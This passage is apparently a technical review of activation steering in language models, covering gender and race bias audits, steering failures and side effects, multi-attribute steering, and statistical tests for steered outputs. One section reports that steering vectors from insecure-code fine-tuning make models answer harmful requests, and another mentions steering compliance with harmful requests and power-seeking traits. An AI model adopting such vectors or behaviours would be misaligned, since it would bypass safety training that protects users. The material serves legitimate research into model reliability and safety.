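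Both tests found less bias on the admissions and medicine tasks, usually under one point. Cyberey and colleagues included these tasks to show that steering doesn't indicate bias on every task. This is useful evidence, but they ran no random-direction control on the courtroom and credit tasks.

To check how stable the scores were, Cyberey and colleagues built a second set of vectors from texts in which people had written both as themselves and as someone of another race. For gender, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.97, and Llama's credit slope barely changed, from −5.1 to −4.8. But Saul's conviction slope fell from 19.7 to 4.6. They attribute this to the two Saul vectors coming from different layers and having different scales. That may be right, but the most striking number in the audit still depends heavily on which vector they used.

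### Checking the credit result with names

If Llama treats men and women differently on credit, the difference should also appear when the text contains stronger gender clues. The team inserted first names from US birth records into the 1,000 profiles without stating a gender. The share of babies with each name who were girls correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the name's projection on the gender vector, so the vector reflects how people use names.

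The table shows the gap in "Bad" predictions between feminine and masculine names, first for only the most one-sided names, then for a wider set that includes names nearly as one-sided.

| Model | Steering, first / second vector | "Male" changed to "female" | Most one-sided names | Wider set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 / −4.82 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 / −0.93 | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
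| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 / −1.78 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3 | −3.66 / −2.15 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

(For Qwen, the figures −1.78 and −1.30 change places in another of the paper's tables.)

The audit's best evidence that steering can find a real effect comes from Fin-Llama3, the finance model. It seemed to rate women as slightly worse risks when the profile stated gender, but both steering vectors and the names gave the opposite result. Names are ordinary text, so interference with the hidden states can't be the only explanation.

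However, Llama's score fell surprisingly steeply, from a gap of 4.3 points to 1.3, when names given to girls about 95% of the time were added. Such names should be nearly as strong a clue as names given only to girls. The most one-sided names may also suggest a particular age or ethnic background, because they may be rarer. Very common girls' names have probably gone to a few boys as well. The names test is therefore better evidence for the direction of the steering result than for its size.

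### What steering did to the other facts

Cyberey and colleagues also asked whether steering changes how much the model relies on facts such as credit history. They measured this with the first-order Sobol' index, the share of the variation in the output that one input explains:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

The numerator is the variance of the average outcome across the values of xᵢ. Suppose a bad credit history adds 10 points to a predicted risk of 40 and a good one subtracts 10, while low savings add 5 and high savings subtract 5. If all four combinations are equally common, the total variance is 10² + 5² = 125. Credit history has an index of 100/125 = 0.8, and savings have an index of 25/125 = 0.2.

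For the credit task, the team computed the index for profiles without gender or names, then again after each kind of change. These are the results for Ministral-8B, where both gender vectors gave the same figures:

| Fact about the applicant | No gender or name | Gender stated | Name inserted | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Length of employment | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
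| Checking account | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Instalment rate | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Savings | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Across the five most influential facts in all four models, steering changed the index by at most 0.01, and stating the gender changed it by at most 0.02. Inserting a name changed it by as much as 0.07, raising the index for the checking account in Qwen from 0.15 to 0.22. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering isolates gender better than editing the text does.

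They report similar results for admissions, but steering no longer came closest to the baseline. Ministral's index for grades was 0.63 at baseline, without names. It was 0.60 with names, 0.58 or 0.59 with steering, depending on the vector, and 0.69 with gender and race stated. Llama's index was 0.41 at baseline, 0.40 with either kind of text edit, and 0.39 and 0.38 with the two race vectors. The changes are still small, but they don't support a general claim that steering isolates the attribute best.

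A more basic limitation is that the Sobol' index can't detect a change that affects every applicant equally. If steering added 10 points to everyone's risk in the example above, the indices would still be 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose steering towards women made every applicant seem a little more like a nurse, and the model rated nurses as lower credit risks. Every predicted risk would fall, making the slope negative, but credit history would matter exactly as much as before. The test can therefore show that steering doesn't scramble the profile without showing that the vector contains only gender.

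The credit figures are also averages over strengths from 0 to 1, so they cover only the feminine half of the range, and opposite changes at different strengths could cancel. The index assumes that the inputs are independent, in which case the indices add up to at most 1, but Fin-Llama3's top five add up to 1.15. Cyberey and colleagues note that a few facts in the profiles, such as age and housing, are correlated. They don't report these indices for the courtroom task, where the steering slopes were largest.

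### Stereotypes inside the vector

Cyberey and colleagues want the vector to include stereotypes. Their method assumes that the source texts express gender both explicitly, through words such as pronouns, and implicitly, through traits and occupations that the model associates with gender. They argue that a model that seems fair when only the explicit words change can still discriminate based on the implicit clues. Nobody can list all of those clues, so an audit that swaps words will miss some.

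In sample texts from the 2025 paper, steering Qwen-1.8B along gender also changed the character's job. Without steering, the model described a man named Robert as an engineer. Steered towards women, it described Robert as a woman who works in marketing for a fashion company and wears pencil skirts. Steered further towards men, it described him as having a construction company. There is only one text for each setting, so the exact jobs may be due to chance, but both steered jobs fit gender stereotypes.

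A decision can therefore change because of the stereotyped content and not because of gender itself. Let the first coordinate be stated gender and the second be typically feminine jobs and traits, and let the vector be v̂ = (0.8, 0.6). If a credit model ignores gender completely but raises the risk by 5 points per unit of the second coordinate, its slope along v̂ is

0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3

The audit would report 3 points of gender bias in a model that doesn't use gender. Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the second coordinate represents. A bank may have good reason to consider a customer's job, but it has no good reason to penalise someone for sounding nurturing.

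Removing the component has the same problem. A woman described in typically feminine terms might be at (2, 1) relative to the neutral average, which gives ρ = 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2v̂ leaves (0.24, −0.32), so the text still describes a woman, but with slightly masculine traits. Similarly, in one sample text, after Cyberey and colleagues removed the gender component, a woman named Tiffany remained "she" but became a muscular professional athlete with broad shoulders. The audit's "neutral" starting point may therefore not be neutral on gender or on stereotypes taken separately.

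### When naming race gives the opposite answer

The race results bear directly on this dispute. In a further test of the courtroom task, the prompt stated the defendant's race. The table gives the difference in conviction rates in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning more convictions for Black defendants. The steering columns give slopes.

| Model | Race stated | Dialect changed | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, second vector |
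|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −14.44 | −1.41 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −7.78 | −0.29 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −6.35 | −1.88 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | −14.70 | 2.91 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Stating in the prompt that a defendant was Black lowered the conviction rate in all four models, while steering towards "Black" raised it. In Ahsan and colleagues' depression test, by contrast, patching the gender had almost the same effect as stating it.

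Cyberey and colleagues see the disagreement between stated race and dialect as a sign that text-based tests are unreliable. They suggest it probably arose because the models often assigned a sentence to a different race from its dataset label. That could explain why changing the dialect had so little effect, but not why steering and stated race disagree, because the second vector came from texts that weren't chosen for their dialect, and its slopes have the same signs as the first vector's.

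One possible explanation, which would support the audit, is that a model becomes lenient when it reads "a Black man" because developers train chat models not to be openly racist. Steering uses no such words, so it could reveal a prejudice that the training left in place. The courtroom task comes from research on covert racism against speakers of African American English.

The other explanation is that the vector contains more than race. The dialect vector comes partly from tweets in African American English and their standard equivalents, so it may contain informality or slang, along with whatever else the model associates with them. Let the first coordinate now be race and the second be this associated content. If the conviction rate falls by 10 points per unit of the first and rises by 15 per unit of the second, the slope along (0.8, 0.6) is

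0.8 × (−10) + 0.6 × 15 = 1

Naming race lowers convictions in this model, while steering raises them. The real results are as consistent with this pattern as with hidden prejudice. The audit therefore supports the claim that these models' verdicts depend on something they associate with race. It doesn't establish that they would convict a person more often for being Black, and the only direct test of that gave the opposite result.

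A vector built from prompts that differ only in the words "Black" and "white" would contain less dialect and style, so it would help decide between the two explanations. If steering along it also led to more convictions, hidden prejudice would be the better explanation.

The names test supports the audit more strongly on gender and credit, but it can't settle the dispute there either. Names are also associated with age, class and ethnicity, so a name and a vector can produce the same result because both bring in the same extra associations.

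### Can a gender vector leave stereotypes out?

*Dual Debiasing* (2025) argues that language models should keep factual gender information, such as the link between "woman" and "she", and lose stereotypes, such as the idea that business is a male domain. An auditor measuring the effect of gender alone would also need to separate the two.

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) found gender stereotypes and factual gender "severely entangled" in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. They looked for circuits, small parts of a network that are enough to reproduce most of its behaviour on a task. In Llama, the circuit for completing "The nurse identifies as" fully reproduced the model's performance on "She identifies as". Switching off the neurons most relevant to stereotypes also made both models much worse at factual gender. Part of the overlap between the circuits may come from the answers, since the model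 completes both prompts with "female" and needs some of the same components to produce that word. Circuits carried over better between tasks with the same kind of answer, but the difference was small.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, had more success with Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders to split hidden states into features, then switched off selected features. This reduced the model's tendency to link professions with a gender or race, but the model could still tell people's gender or race from their names. In one case, the measure of profession bias fell by 6% and accuracy on names rose by 0.75%. So profession bias can be partly separated from the ability to recognize gender or race, at least in that model. But their control task used only names, and the same kind of intervention increased bias on a task about education.

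Cyberey and colleagues already have the data for a simpler attempt. Their sentences are labeled by whether the person fits the stereotype, so they could build a set with equal numbers of nurturing women, nurturing men, aggressive women and aggressive men. The traits would then cancel in a plain mean difference, as topics did in Ondov and colleagues' symmetric augmentation.

The weighting could bring them back. Suppose a model gives nurturing women a score of 0.9 and aggressive women 0.6, and call the two traits 1 and −1. The weighted average trait of the women is then

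(0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1)) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.2

although the set is perfectly balanced. If the scores for men mirror these, their average is −0.2, and the vector again points partly towards nurturing. An auditor who wants gender without the stereotypes would have to give up the weights, or choose them so that the traits still balance.

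## When steering vectors fail or disturb other traits

A vector built from perfectly balanced examples can still fail on an individual text or change other traits of the text. Researchers have measured both problems mostly with traits other than sex and age, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and brevity. Their experiments suggest what to check in a sex or age vector, but the error rates could be quite different.

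### Texts that move the wrong way

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat towards 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each behaviour had its own set of questions with two possible answers. Braun appended each answer to 250 of the questions and used the mean difference between the hidden states for the two answers as the vector. Braun then tested the vector on 500 other questions by measuring the gap between the model's scores for the two answers.

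On average the gap moved in the intended direction, but for about a third of the questions it moved the other way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and 50% is no better than chance. These figures include every movement, however small, so they don't mean that a third of the model's answers flipped.

Braun found that the training examples themselves predict which behaviours are hard to steer. Let dᵢ be the difference between the hidden states for the two answers to question i. The steering vector v is the average of these differences, and their agreement is

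agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

Behaviours with higher agreement moved further and had fewer reversals. If all the differences have the same length L, the length of v is L times the agreement, because the parts that point in conflicting directions cancel. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the differences were about twice as long as v, which implies an agreement of roughly 0.5. In the least steerable ones, they were more than four times as long, which implies an agreement below 0.25.

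Ondov and colleagues could calculate this for their sex vector from their existing abstracts. Each dᵢ would come from subtracting the embedding of a trial's female version from that of its male version. Agreement should be fairly high, since most rewrites change the same few words. It is probably lower for age, where a rewrite may have to change a school test in one abstract and a dose in another. Even 50 unrelated differences would have an average cosine of about 1/√50 = 0.14 with their own mean, so only values well above that are informative.

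The separation between the two groups also predicted success. Braun measured each training example's position along the vector and calculated

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √((variance₁ + variance₂) / 2)

d′ is the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations. For sex, a good vector should produce two clusters with little overlap. For age, d′ depends heavily on which ages are compared. Suppose a trial's position along the vector rises by 1 for every 20 years of age, and trials at any given age have a standard deviation of 1. Trials in 9-year-olds and 75-year-olds have a d′ of 3.3, while trials in 55-year-olds and 65-year-olds have a d′ of 0.5. A high d′ between children and older adults therefore doesn't show that the vector can make the text describe a patient ten years older.

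Separation, like a classifier's accuracy, should be measured on new texts. For two random groups of 50 texts each, whose embeddings have 1,024 independent coordinates of equal spread, d′ measured on those same texts would be about √(2 × 1,024 / 50) = 6.4 even if the groups didn't truly differ. Correlations between the coordinates of real embeddings lower this figure, but it could still be large enough to mislead.

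Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with instructions or worked examples, and the resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. None worked clearly best, and each moved 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun argues that this is because a single fixed direction can't represent these behaviours well. But Braun tested all seven vectors for each behaviour on the same questions, so some sets of questions may be harder to influence.

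*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) traces steering failures partly to components of the vector that can work against the intended behaviour, even when the vector as a whole is useful. It measures how strongly a model's behaviour responds to a small change in the vector along each direction. Keeping only the part of the vector along the most sensitive directions reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, for 53% to 100% of inputs.

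One of these general tests included gender, and steering worked poorly for it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied a model's final output step directly to the hidden states of earlier layers to see whether they already gave the right next word. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well a mean-difference vector steered the concept. Gender was an exception because steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012, despite an accuracy of 0.50.

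Billa attributes the failure to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. But the probability could still have risen by up to 0.6, so something else probably went wrong. Cyberey and colleagues raised the probability of "she" in Qwen-1.8B with their weighted vector, so not all gender vectors fail this way.

### When changing sex also changes age

Even a vector that moves every text in the right direction may move it along other directions too. Let s and a be sex and age vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.2. A text's position along the age vector is h · a. After one unit of steering along s, it becomes

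(h + s) · a = h · a + s · a = h · a + 0.2

So the text has also moved 0.2 units along the age vector. To prevent this, subtract the shared part from the sex vector:

u = s − 0.2a

Now u · a = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and steering along u leaves the position along the age vector unchanged. The cost is small here, since u · s = 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. For a general cosine c, one unit of the corrected vector gives 1 − c² units of movement along the original one:

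| Cosine between the two vectors | Unwanted movement before correction | Intended movement left after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.24 |

Steering harder can make up for the lost movement, but it also amplifies any noise in the vector.

The correction is a good idea if the shared part comes from unbalanced data, for example because the women in the training texts happened to be older than the men. But sex and age are also linked in the world. "Grandmother" and "menopause" indicate both, and subtracting the age vector removes some of what makes these words female. The calculation can't separate this link from an accidental imbalance, because both contribute to the same cosine.

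The correction also keeps age the same when sex changes, which a researcher may not always want. Suppose women develop a certain disease ten years later than men on average. Age should stay the same if the aim is to describe the same patient with a different sex, but to describe a realistic trial in women, the participants should become older, and the corrected vector would prevent that. The corrected vector could also move the embedding to a combination of traits that is rare in the decoder's training data.

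Shared source data can inflate the cosine between two vectors. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) tested emotion vectors in a speech model and found that about a third of the similarity between two emotions came from using the same speakers for both. When the speakers differed, two "angry" vectors had a similarity of 0.65, while "angry" and "surprise" had a similarity of 0.60. Shared topics or writing style could likewise raise the cosine between a sex vector and an age vector made from the same abstracts. Building each vector twice from separate abstracts would show how similar two versions of the same vector are, providing a baseline for the cosine of 0.2.

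### Why the cosine doesn't predict behaviour

Movement along an age vector can differ from the resulting change of age in the text, because later layers transform the steered hidden states. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They took 67 behaviours of AI assistants, in areas such as coding, tutoring and safety, and steered three open models towards each behaviour for which they had a working vector. Another model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

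Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on another in 33% to 50% of pairs, depending on the model. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best alternative explained 23%.

One reason is that side effects often aren't mutual. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs 18% to 26% of the time. The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these differences. Ong and colleagues also cite a study of personality traits by Bhandari and others that found making vectors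 orthogonal (at right angles to each other) didn't end the interference.

Ong and colleagues' own forecast follows the vector through the model. From unsteered text, they fitted a matrix W that predicts later hidden states from earlier ones, and a probe r that estimates each behaviour from the later states. For sex and age, the forecast would be

effect of sex steering on age ≈ (W s) · r_age

The reverse effect is (W a) · r_sex, which can have a different size and sign. For the strongest tenth of predicted side effects, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecast is useful for deciding what to test, but it isn't accurate enough to replace testing. The method hasn't been tried on a person's sex or age.

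### Steering two traits at once

Someone who wants to turn a trial in older men into one in girls has to change both traits. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, studied such combinations, mainly in Llama 2 7B Chat. Their method describes a hidden state h by how much of each vector it contains:

h = r + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

Here r is the part at right angles to both vectors. Like Cyberey and colleagues' replacement rule, the method sets z₁ and z₂ to chosen values instead of adding a fixed amount. Because it sets both together, the order doesn't matter.

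The team call this orthogonalisation, but it differs from subtracting the shared part because changing z₁ alone still moves the hidden state along the original v₁. With the sex and age vectors above, each unit of sex would change the position along the age vector by 0.2, even though the age coordinate z₂ stays fixed.

To measure interference, the team varied the strength of one trait and recorded the standard deviation of the model's score for the other. These are averages over pairs of AI-safety traits, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, whose vectors had cosines from 0.62 to 0.87:

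| Method | Interference (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Add both vectors | 1.51 |
| Set each trait in turn, with the measured trait first | 0.98 |
| Set each trait in turn, with the measured trait second | 0.36 |
| Set both together in the new coordinates | 0.83 |

Setting the traits one after the other gives an interference of about 0.67, averaged over the two orders, which is lower than when they are set together. So most of the improvement over plain addition seems to come from setting a value instead of adding one. The new coordinates mainly remove the advantage of whichever trait is set last.

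The team's main example was a chatbot that should be warm without being sycophantic. Steering against sycophancy cut sycophantic answers from 85.0% to 46.0%, but it also cut warm answers from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding a warmth vector raised warm answers only to 30.0%. Setting both traits in the new coordinates raised them to 43.0%, still well below the original 61.5%. The training data contained hardly any examples that were warm but not sycophantic.

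Changing coordinates cannot supply the missing examples. They would be easier to produce for sex and age, because one could rewrite each abstract for boys, girls, older men and older women. Every combination would then be equally common, so neither vector would pick up the other trait from an imbalance in the sample.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that plain addition can also work. In four Llama and Qwen models, they steered the language of the answer together with either its brevity or the model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. They added each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. This changed both traits at once, and it partly worked when they steered all three together. The combinations succeeded when the vectors were nearly at right angles and became less reliable as the cosine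 between them rose.

A sex vector and an age vector could likewise go into different layers of a chatbot, but with ctELM both have to go into the same embedding. Neither team tested sex or age.

### Damage outside the target

Some steering vectors change behavior far beyond related traits. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a steering vector can transfer this effect to a model without changing the model's weights.

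They trained a copy of a model on insecure code, ran the original and the copy on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states. Then they added these vectors to the original model at several layers and gave it harmful requests from two standard safety tests. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model rated it harmful and coherent.

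On StrongREJECT, one of the two tests, the six original models gave such answers to between 0% and 2.9% of requests. Steering raised this to between 11.2% and 57.5%. In every model, steering did more damage than training on the insecure code. Vectors from training on secure code caused no comparable rise.

In Qwen3.5-27B, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.3% at a steering strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 0% at 5. At that strength, only 4 of 313 answers passed the coherence check. A count of unwanted changes can therefore fall simply because the model no longer writes sensible text. At a strength of 3, the share was 12.8% in this series but 23.3% in the main experiment, so it depends on more than steering strength.

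These vectors came from training on harmful behaviour, and the secure-code result suggests that the harmful source matters. The study shows that a vector can affect requests very different from the texts used to build it, but it gives no evidence that a sex or age vector would make a model misaligned.

In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Lu and Rimsky (2024) built vectors for gender, race and religious bias from pairs of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers. They added each vector while they asked Llama 2 7B Chat to complete phrases such as "The woman worked as a", expecting more stereotypes. Instead, the model refused to complete the phrases and called them offensive, even at much higher strengths.

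Adding the bias vectors made refusals more likely, even though all of them had a negative cosine similarity to a vector for refusing requests, which should have made refusals less likely. The gender and race bias vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to each other, much higher than in the version of the model without chat training. Lu and Rimsky suggest that chat training taught the model to treat different kinds of bias as one category of things to refuse.

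The vectors represented stereotyping, not whether a person is a man or a woman, and the paper shows sample answers without counting refusals. Llama 2 is also an old model. But refusals would be easy to miss in a gender-steering study that counts only pronouns, so they are worth recording separately.

### Cleaner vectors

Choosing the right layer can reduce side effects. Billa compared the change in the target word with the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, the ratio of the first change to the second was 0.84 at the layer his method recommends and 0.094 at the middle layer, a common default. The test covers only the next word, so it is unclear how well the method works for a whole biography or trial abstract.

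Another approach is to clean the examples before computing the vector. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network Ahsan and Wallace used to look for race. An SAE splits a hidden state into features, each meant to stand for a single concept, and can rebuild the hidden state after a researcher has strengthened some of them. The SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features.

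For each feature, Zhao and colleagues compared its average activity ā in the two groups of examples:

score = |ā₁ − ā₂| / (variance₁ + variance₂)

The method multiplies the highest-scoring features by 10 to 100, rebuilds the hidden states and computes the vector from those. The noisy features remain, but the amplified ones outweigh them. The tests covered six concepts, including sycophancy and political speech, with 50 prompts each. The table gives the average increase, in percentage points, in the share of answers that showed the concept.

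| Type of vector | Original examples | Denoised examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 9.7 | 18.7 |
| Mean difference | 19.0 | 25.7 |

Denoising helped by 2 to 16 points in every case, and the answers stayed about as relevant. With 50 prompts, a 2-point gain is one answer. The team also tried 35 combinations of feature count and multiplier for Llama, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best one. Switching from a classifier to a plain mean difference helped about as much as denoising the classifier, and the mean difference doesn't require an SAE.

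None of the six concepts was sex or age. The method is particularly weak for these because it can also amplify traits that correlate with them, such as occupation. Suppose a feature for "she" has an average activity of 0.9 in women's biographies and 0.1 in men's, with a variance of 0.1 in each group. Its score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A feature for nursing that averages 0.4 and 0.1, with variances of 0.05, scores 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. A feature for hospitals that averages 0.5 in both groups scores 0. The method would amplify nursing along with "she" but leave hospitals unchanged, because the score measures only how reliably a feature differs between the groups. Balancing occupations across the groups before computing the scores would reduce the nursing feature's score to zero as well.

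## How to test that only the intended attribute changed

Balanced examples and a well-chosen layer make side effects less likely, but you can only tell whether any occurred by checking the generated text. Anyone who can run ctELM could do this, for example after using it to turn 50 trials in men into trials in women. The counts in this example are hypothetical because nobody has published such a test.

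### Write the checklist first

The tester should decide which facts may change before looking at any output. Otherwise it is too easy to excuse whatever the model did.

| | Men to women | Older adults to children |
|---|---|---|
| Should change | Pronouns, "men", "male" | Stated ages, "older adults" |
| May have to change | Sex-specific outcomes, a rule excluding pregnant participants | Dose, consent, questionnaires meant for adults |
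| Must not change | Drug, condition, design, sample size | Drug, condition, design, sample size |

Someone with medical training needs to judge the middle row and should record whether the new text is appropriate, not whether it matches the old text.

Each fact in the last row needs its own yes-or-no question, because a single number for the whole text, such as semantic consistency, can't show which fact changed. The questions also have to be precise. In one reconstruction that Ondov and colleagues printed, ctELM turned "daily interruption of sedation" into "daily sedation" without steering. A question about whether the abstract still mentions sedation would miss this change.

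### Count the trials that switched

Suppose 46 of the 50 steered abstracts describe only women. That is 92%, but another 50 trials would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. For an observed share p of n trials, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.92, n = 50 and z = 1.96 (the value for a 95% interval), Wilson's formula gives a range of 81% to 97%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 0% and 100%. If all 50 trials switched, it would give a range of 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would give 93% to 100%.

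Some abstracts might have described women even without steering. If two of the 50 unsteered outputs describe women, the net change is (46 − 2)/50, or 88%. Zhao and colleagues subtract the unsteered count this way when they score their denoised vectors.

Garbled abstracts should count as failures and stay in the total. When Xenos and colleagues left out concepts with low scores for fluency or relevance, one method's average gain seemed to rise from 96% to 119%, but only because the method had handled those concepts badly.

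### Subtract the decoder's own mistakes

ctELM changes some drugs even when it decodes an unmoved embedding, so the sex vector may not account for every wrong drug in the steered abstracts. For example, if the drug is wrong in 26 of 50 steered abstracts and 20 of 50 unsteered ones, steering accounts for only the net difference of six abstracts, or 12 percentage points.

Both outputs come from the same 50 trials, so the tester should compare them trial by trial:

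| | Steered: right drug | Steered: wrong drug |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered: right drug | 20 | 10 |
| Unsteered: wrong drug | 4 | 16 |

In 36 trials the two outputs are both right or both wrong. Of the other 14, ten went from right to wrong with steering and four went from wrong to right. McNemar's test uses only these 14. If steering made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would happen 18% of the time, so the extra errors could easily be chance.

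An interval is more informative. If b trials got worse and c got better, the difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here that gives a 95% interval from −2 to 26 points, so the test hasn't established whether steering changes the drug. With this much disagreement between the outputs, the tester would need about 150 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12 points.

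If a paper reports only the two totals, readers can't do this calculation or judge the difference. The same 20 and 26 errors could split 6 to 0, which would happen by chance only 3% of the time, or 16 to 10, which would happen 33% of the time.

Testing several facts also makes a false alarm more likely. With five independent facts and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Holm's correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered the open model OLMo, two effects had 95% intervals that excluded zero at one steering strength, but both had a corrected p-value of 0.0549 and missed the 5% threshold.

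### Decode the unmoved embedding again

Two unsteered outputs for the same trial can name different drugs. If each output had an independent 40% chance of naming a wrong drug, exactly one of two unsteered runs would be wrong on 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of trials, or 24 of the 50. If ctELM always got the same 20 trials wrong, this would never happen. A second unsteered run is needed to show which pattern is closer to ctELM's actual behavior.

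The second unsteered run is also needed if a tester keeps only the 30 trials that had the right drug in the first unsteered run, because steering can't spoil a drug that was already wrong. Some of those 30 were right by luck, so a second unsteered run would get some of them wrong too. If every trial had a 40% chance of error, it would get about 12 wrong. The ten errors after steering are therefore not enough to show that steering did damage.

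A better design is to decode each trial ten times without steering and ten times with it, then compare the two error rates for each trial. The resulting 1,000 abstracts come from only 50 trials, and the uncertainty estimate has to reflect that. The bootstrap does this by drawing 50 trials at random with replacement, recalculating the average difference, and repeating thousands of times. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method with concepts in place of trials, drawing 5,000 samples and keeping each concept's steered and unsteered results together.

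### Try other directions of the same length

If steering with the sex vector changes more drugs than using strength zero, the vector may contain information about drugs, or any shift of that size may cause decoding errors. Testing random vectors of the same length can distinguish these explanations. The drug is wrong in both cases, but a better vector is needed only in the first.

Steering along a random direction can itself change the measured outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a random direction lowered a measure labelled SOCIAL by 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 11.2. At the same strength, steering upwards scored 23.7 points above the random direction, and steering downwards scored 17.8 points below it. Compared with no steering, upward steering raised the score by 17.1 points and downward steering lowered it by 24.4. The choice of baseline therefore determines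 which direction looks stronger. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear effect of random directions on how often models declined to answer, but this result comes from a single run.

One random direction is a weak control because it may be unusually harmful or harmless. With 19 random directions, a sex vector no worse than they are would have only a 1 in 20 chance of changing more drugs than any of them.

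Directions made from shuffled labels are probably a better control than directions made from random numbers, because they come from real texts. Yang and colleagues split their training examples into two random groups and subtract one group's average from the other's. For Ondov and colleagues' 50 pairs, the tester could swap the male and female labels in a random 25 pairs, refit the vector and scale it to the original length. The sex difference would then roughly cancel out, while accidental differences between the abstracts would remain.

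### Use new trials and settle the strength beforehand

The 50 test trials should be separate from those used to build the vector and to choose the steering strength. Suppose ten strengths would each switch 80% of trials in the long run. If their results on 50 trials vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 89% on average, so reporting that score would exaggerate the success.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of steering methods, avoids this by choosing each strength on half of its test instructions and scoring it on the other half. Here, the tester could choose the strength on 25 extra trials and then test it once on the 50.

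### Measure the labeller's mistakes

Reading 1,000 abstracts by hand is slow, so a language model will probably do most of the labelling. Testers need to know its error rate, but Ondov and colleagues don't report one for GPT-4o's labels.

Suppose the labelling model catches a share s of the wrong drugs and wrongly flags a share f of the right ones. If the true error rate is p, the model will report

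q = ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, reported rates of 40% and 52% correspond to true rates of 41% and 55%. The labeller's mistakes reduce the measured difference from 14 points to 12.

Labelling mistakes can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose the true rate is 40% with and without steering, but the labeller wrongly flags 15% of the right drugs in steered abstracts, perhaps because their wording is odd. The measured rate will then be 39% without steering and 45% with it. The tester should therefore measure s and f separately on steered and unsteered abstracts, using people who don't know which abstracts were steered. Even with 100 hand-checked texts, finding five mistakes is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 2% to 11%.

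Yang and colleagues use the same labelling model and questions as *AxBench*, where the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with those of five human raters. The raters agreed with one another about as much, with a correlation of 0.57. That is too little agreement for deciding whether a drug name is right. Factual yes-or-no questions should produce more agreement.

### RAVEL and the score for doing nothing

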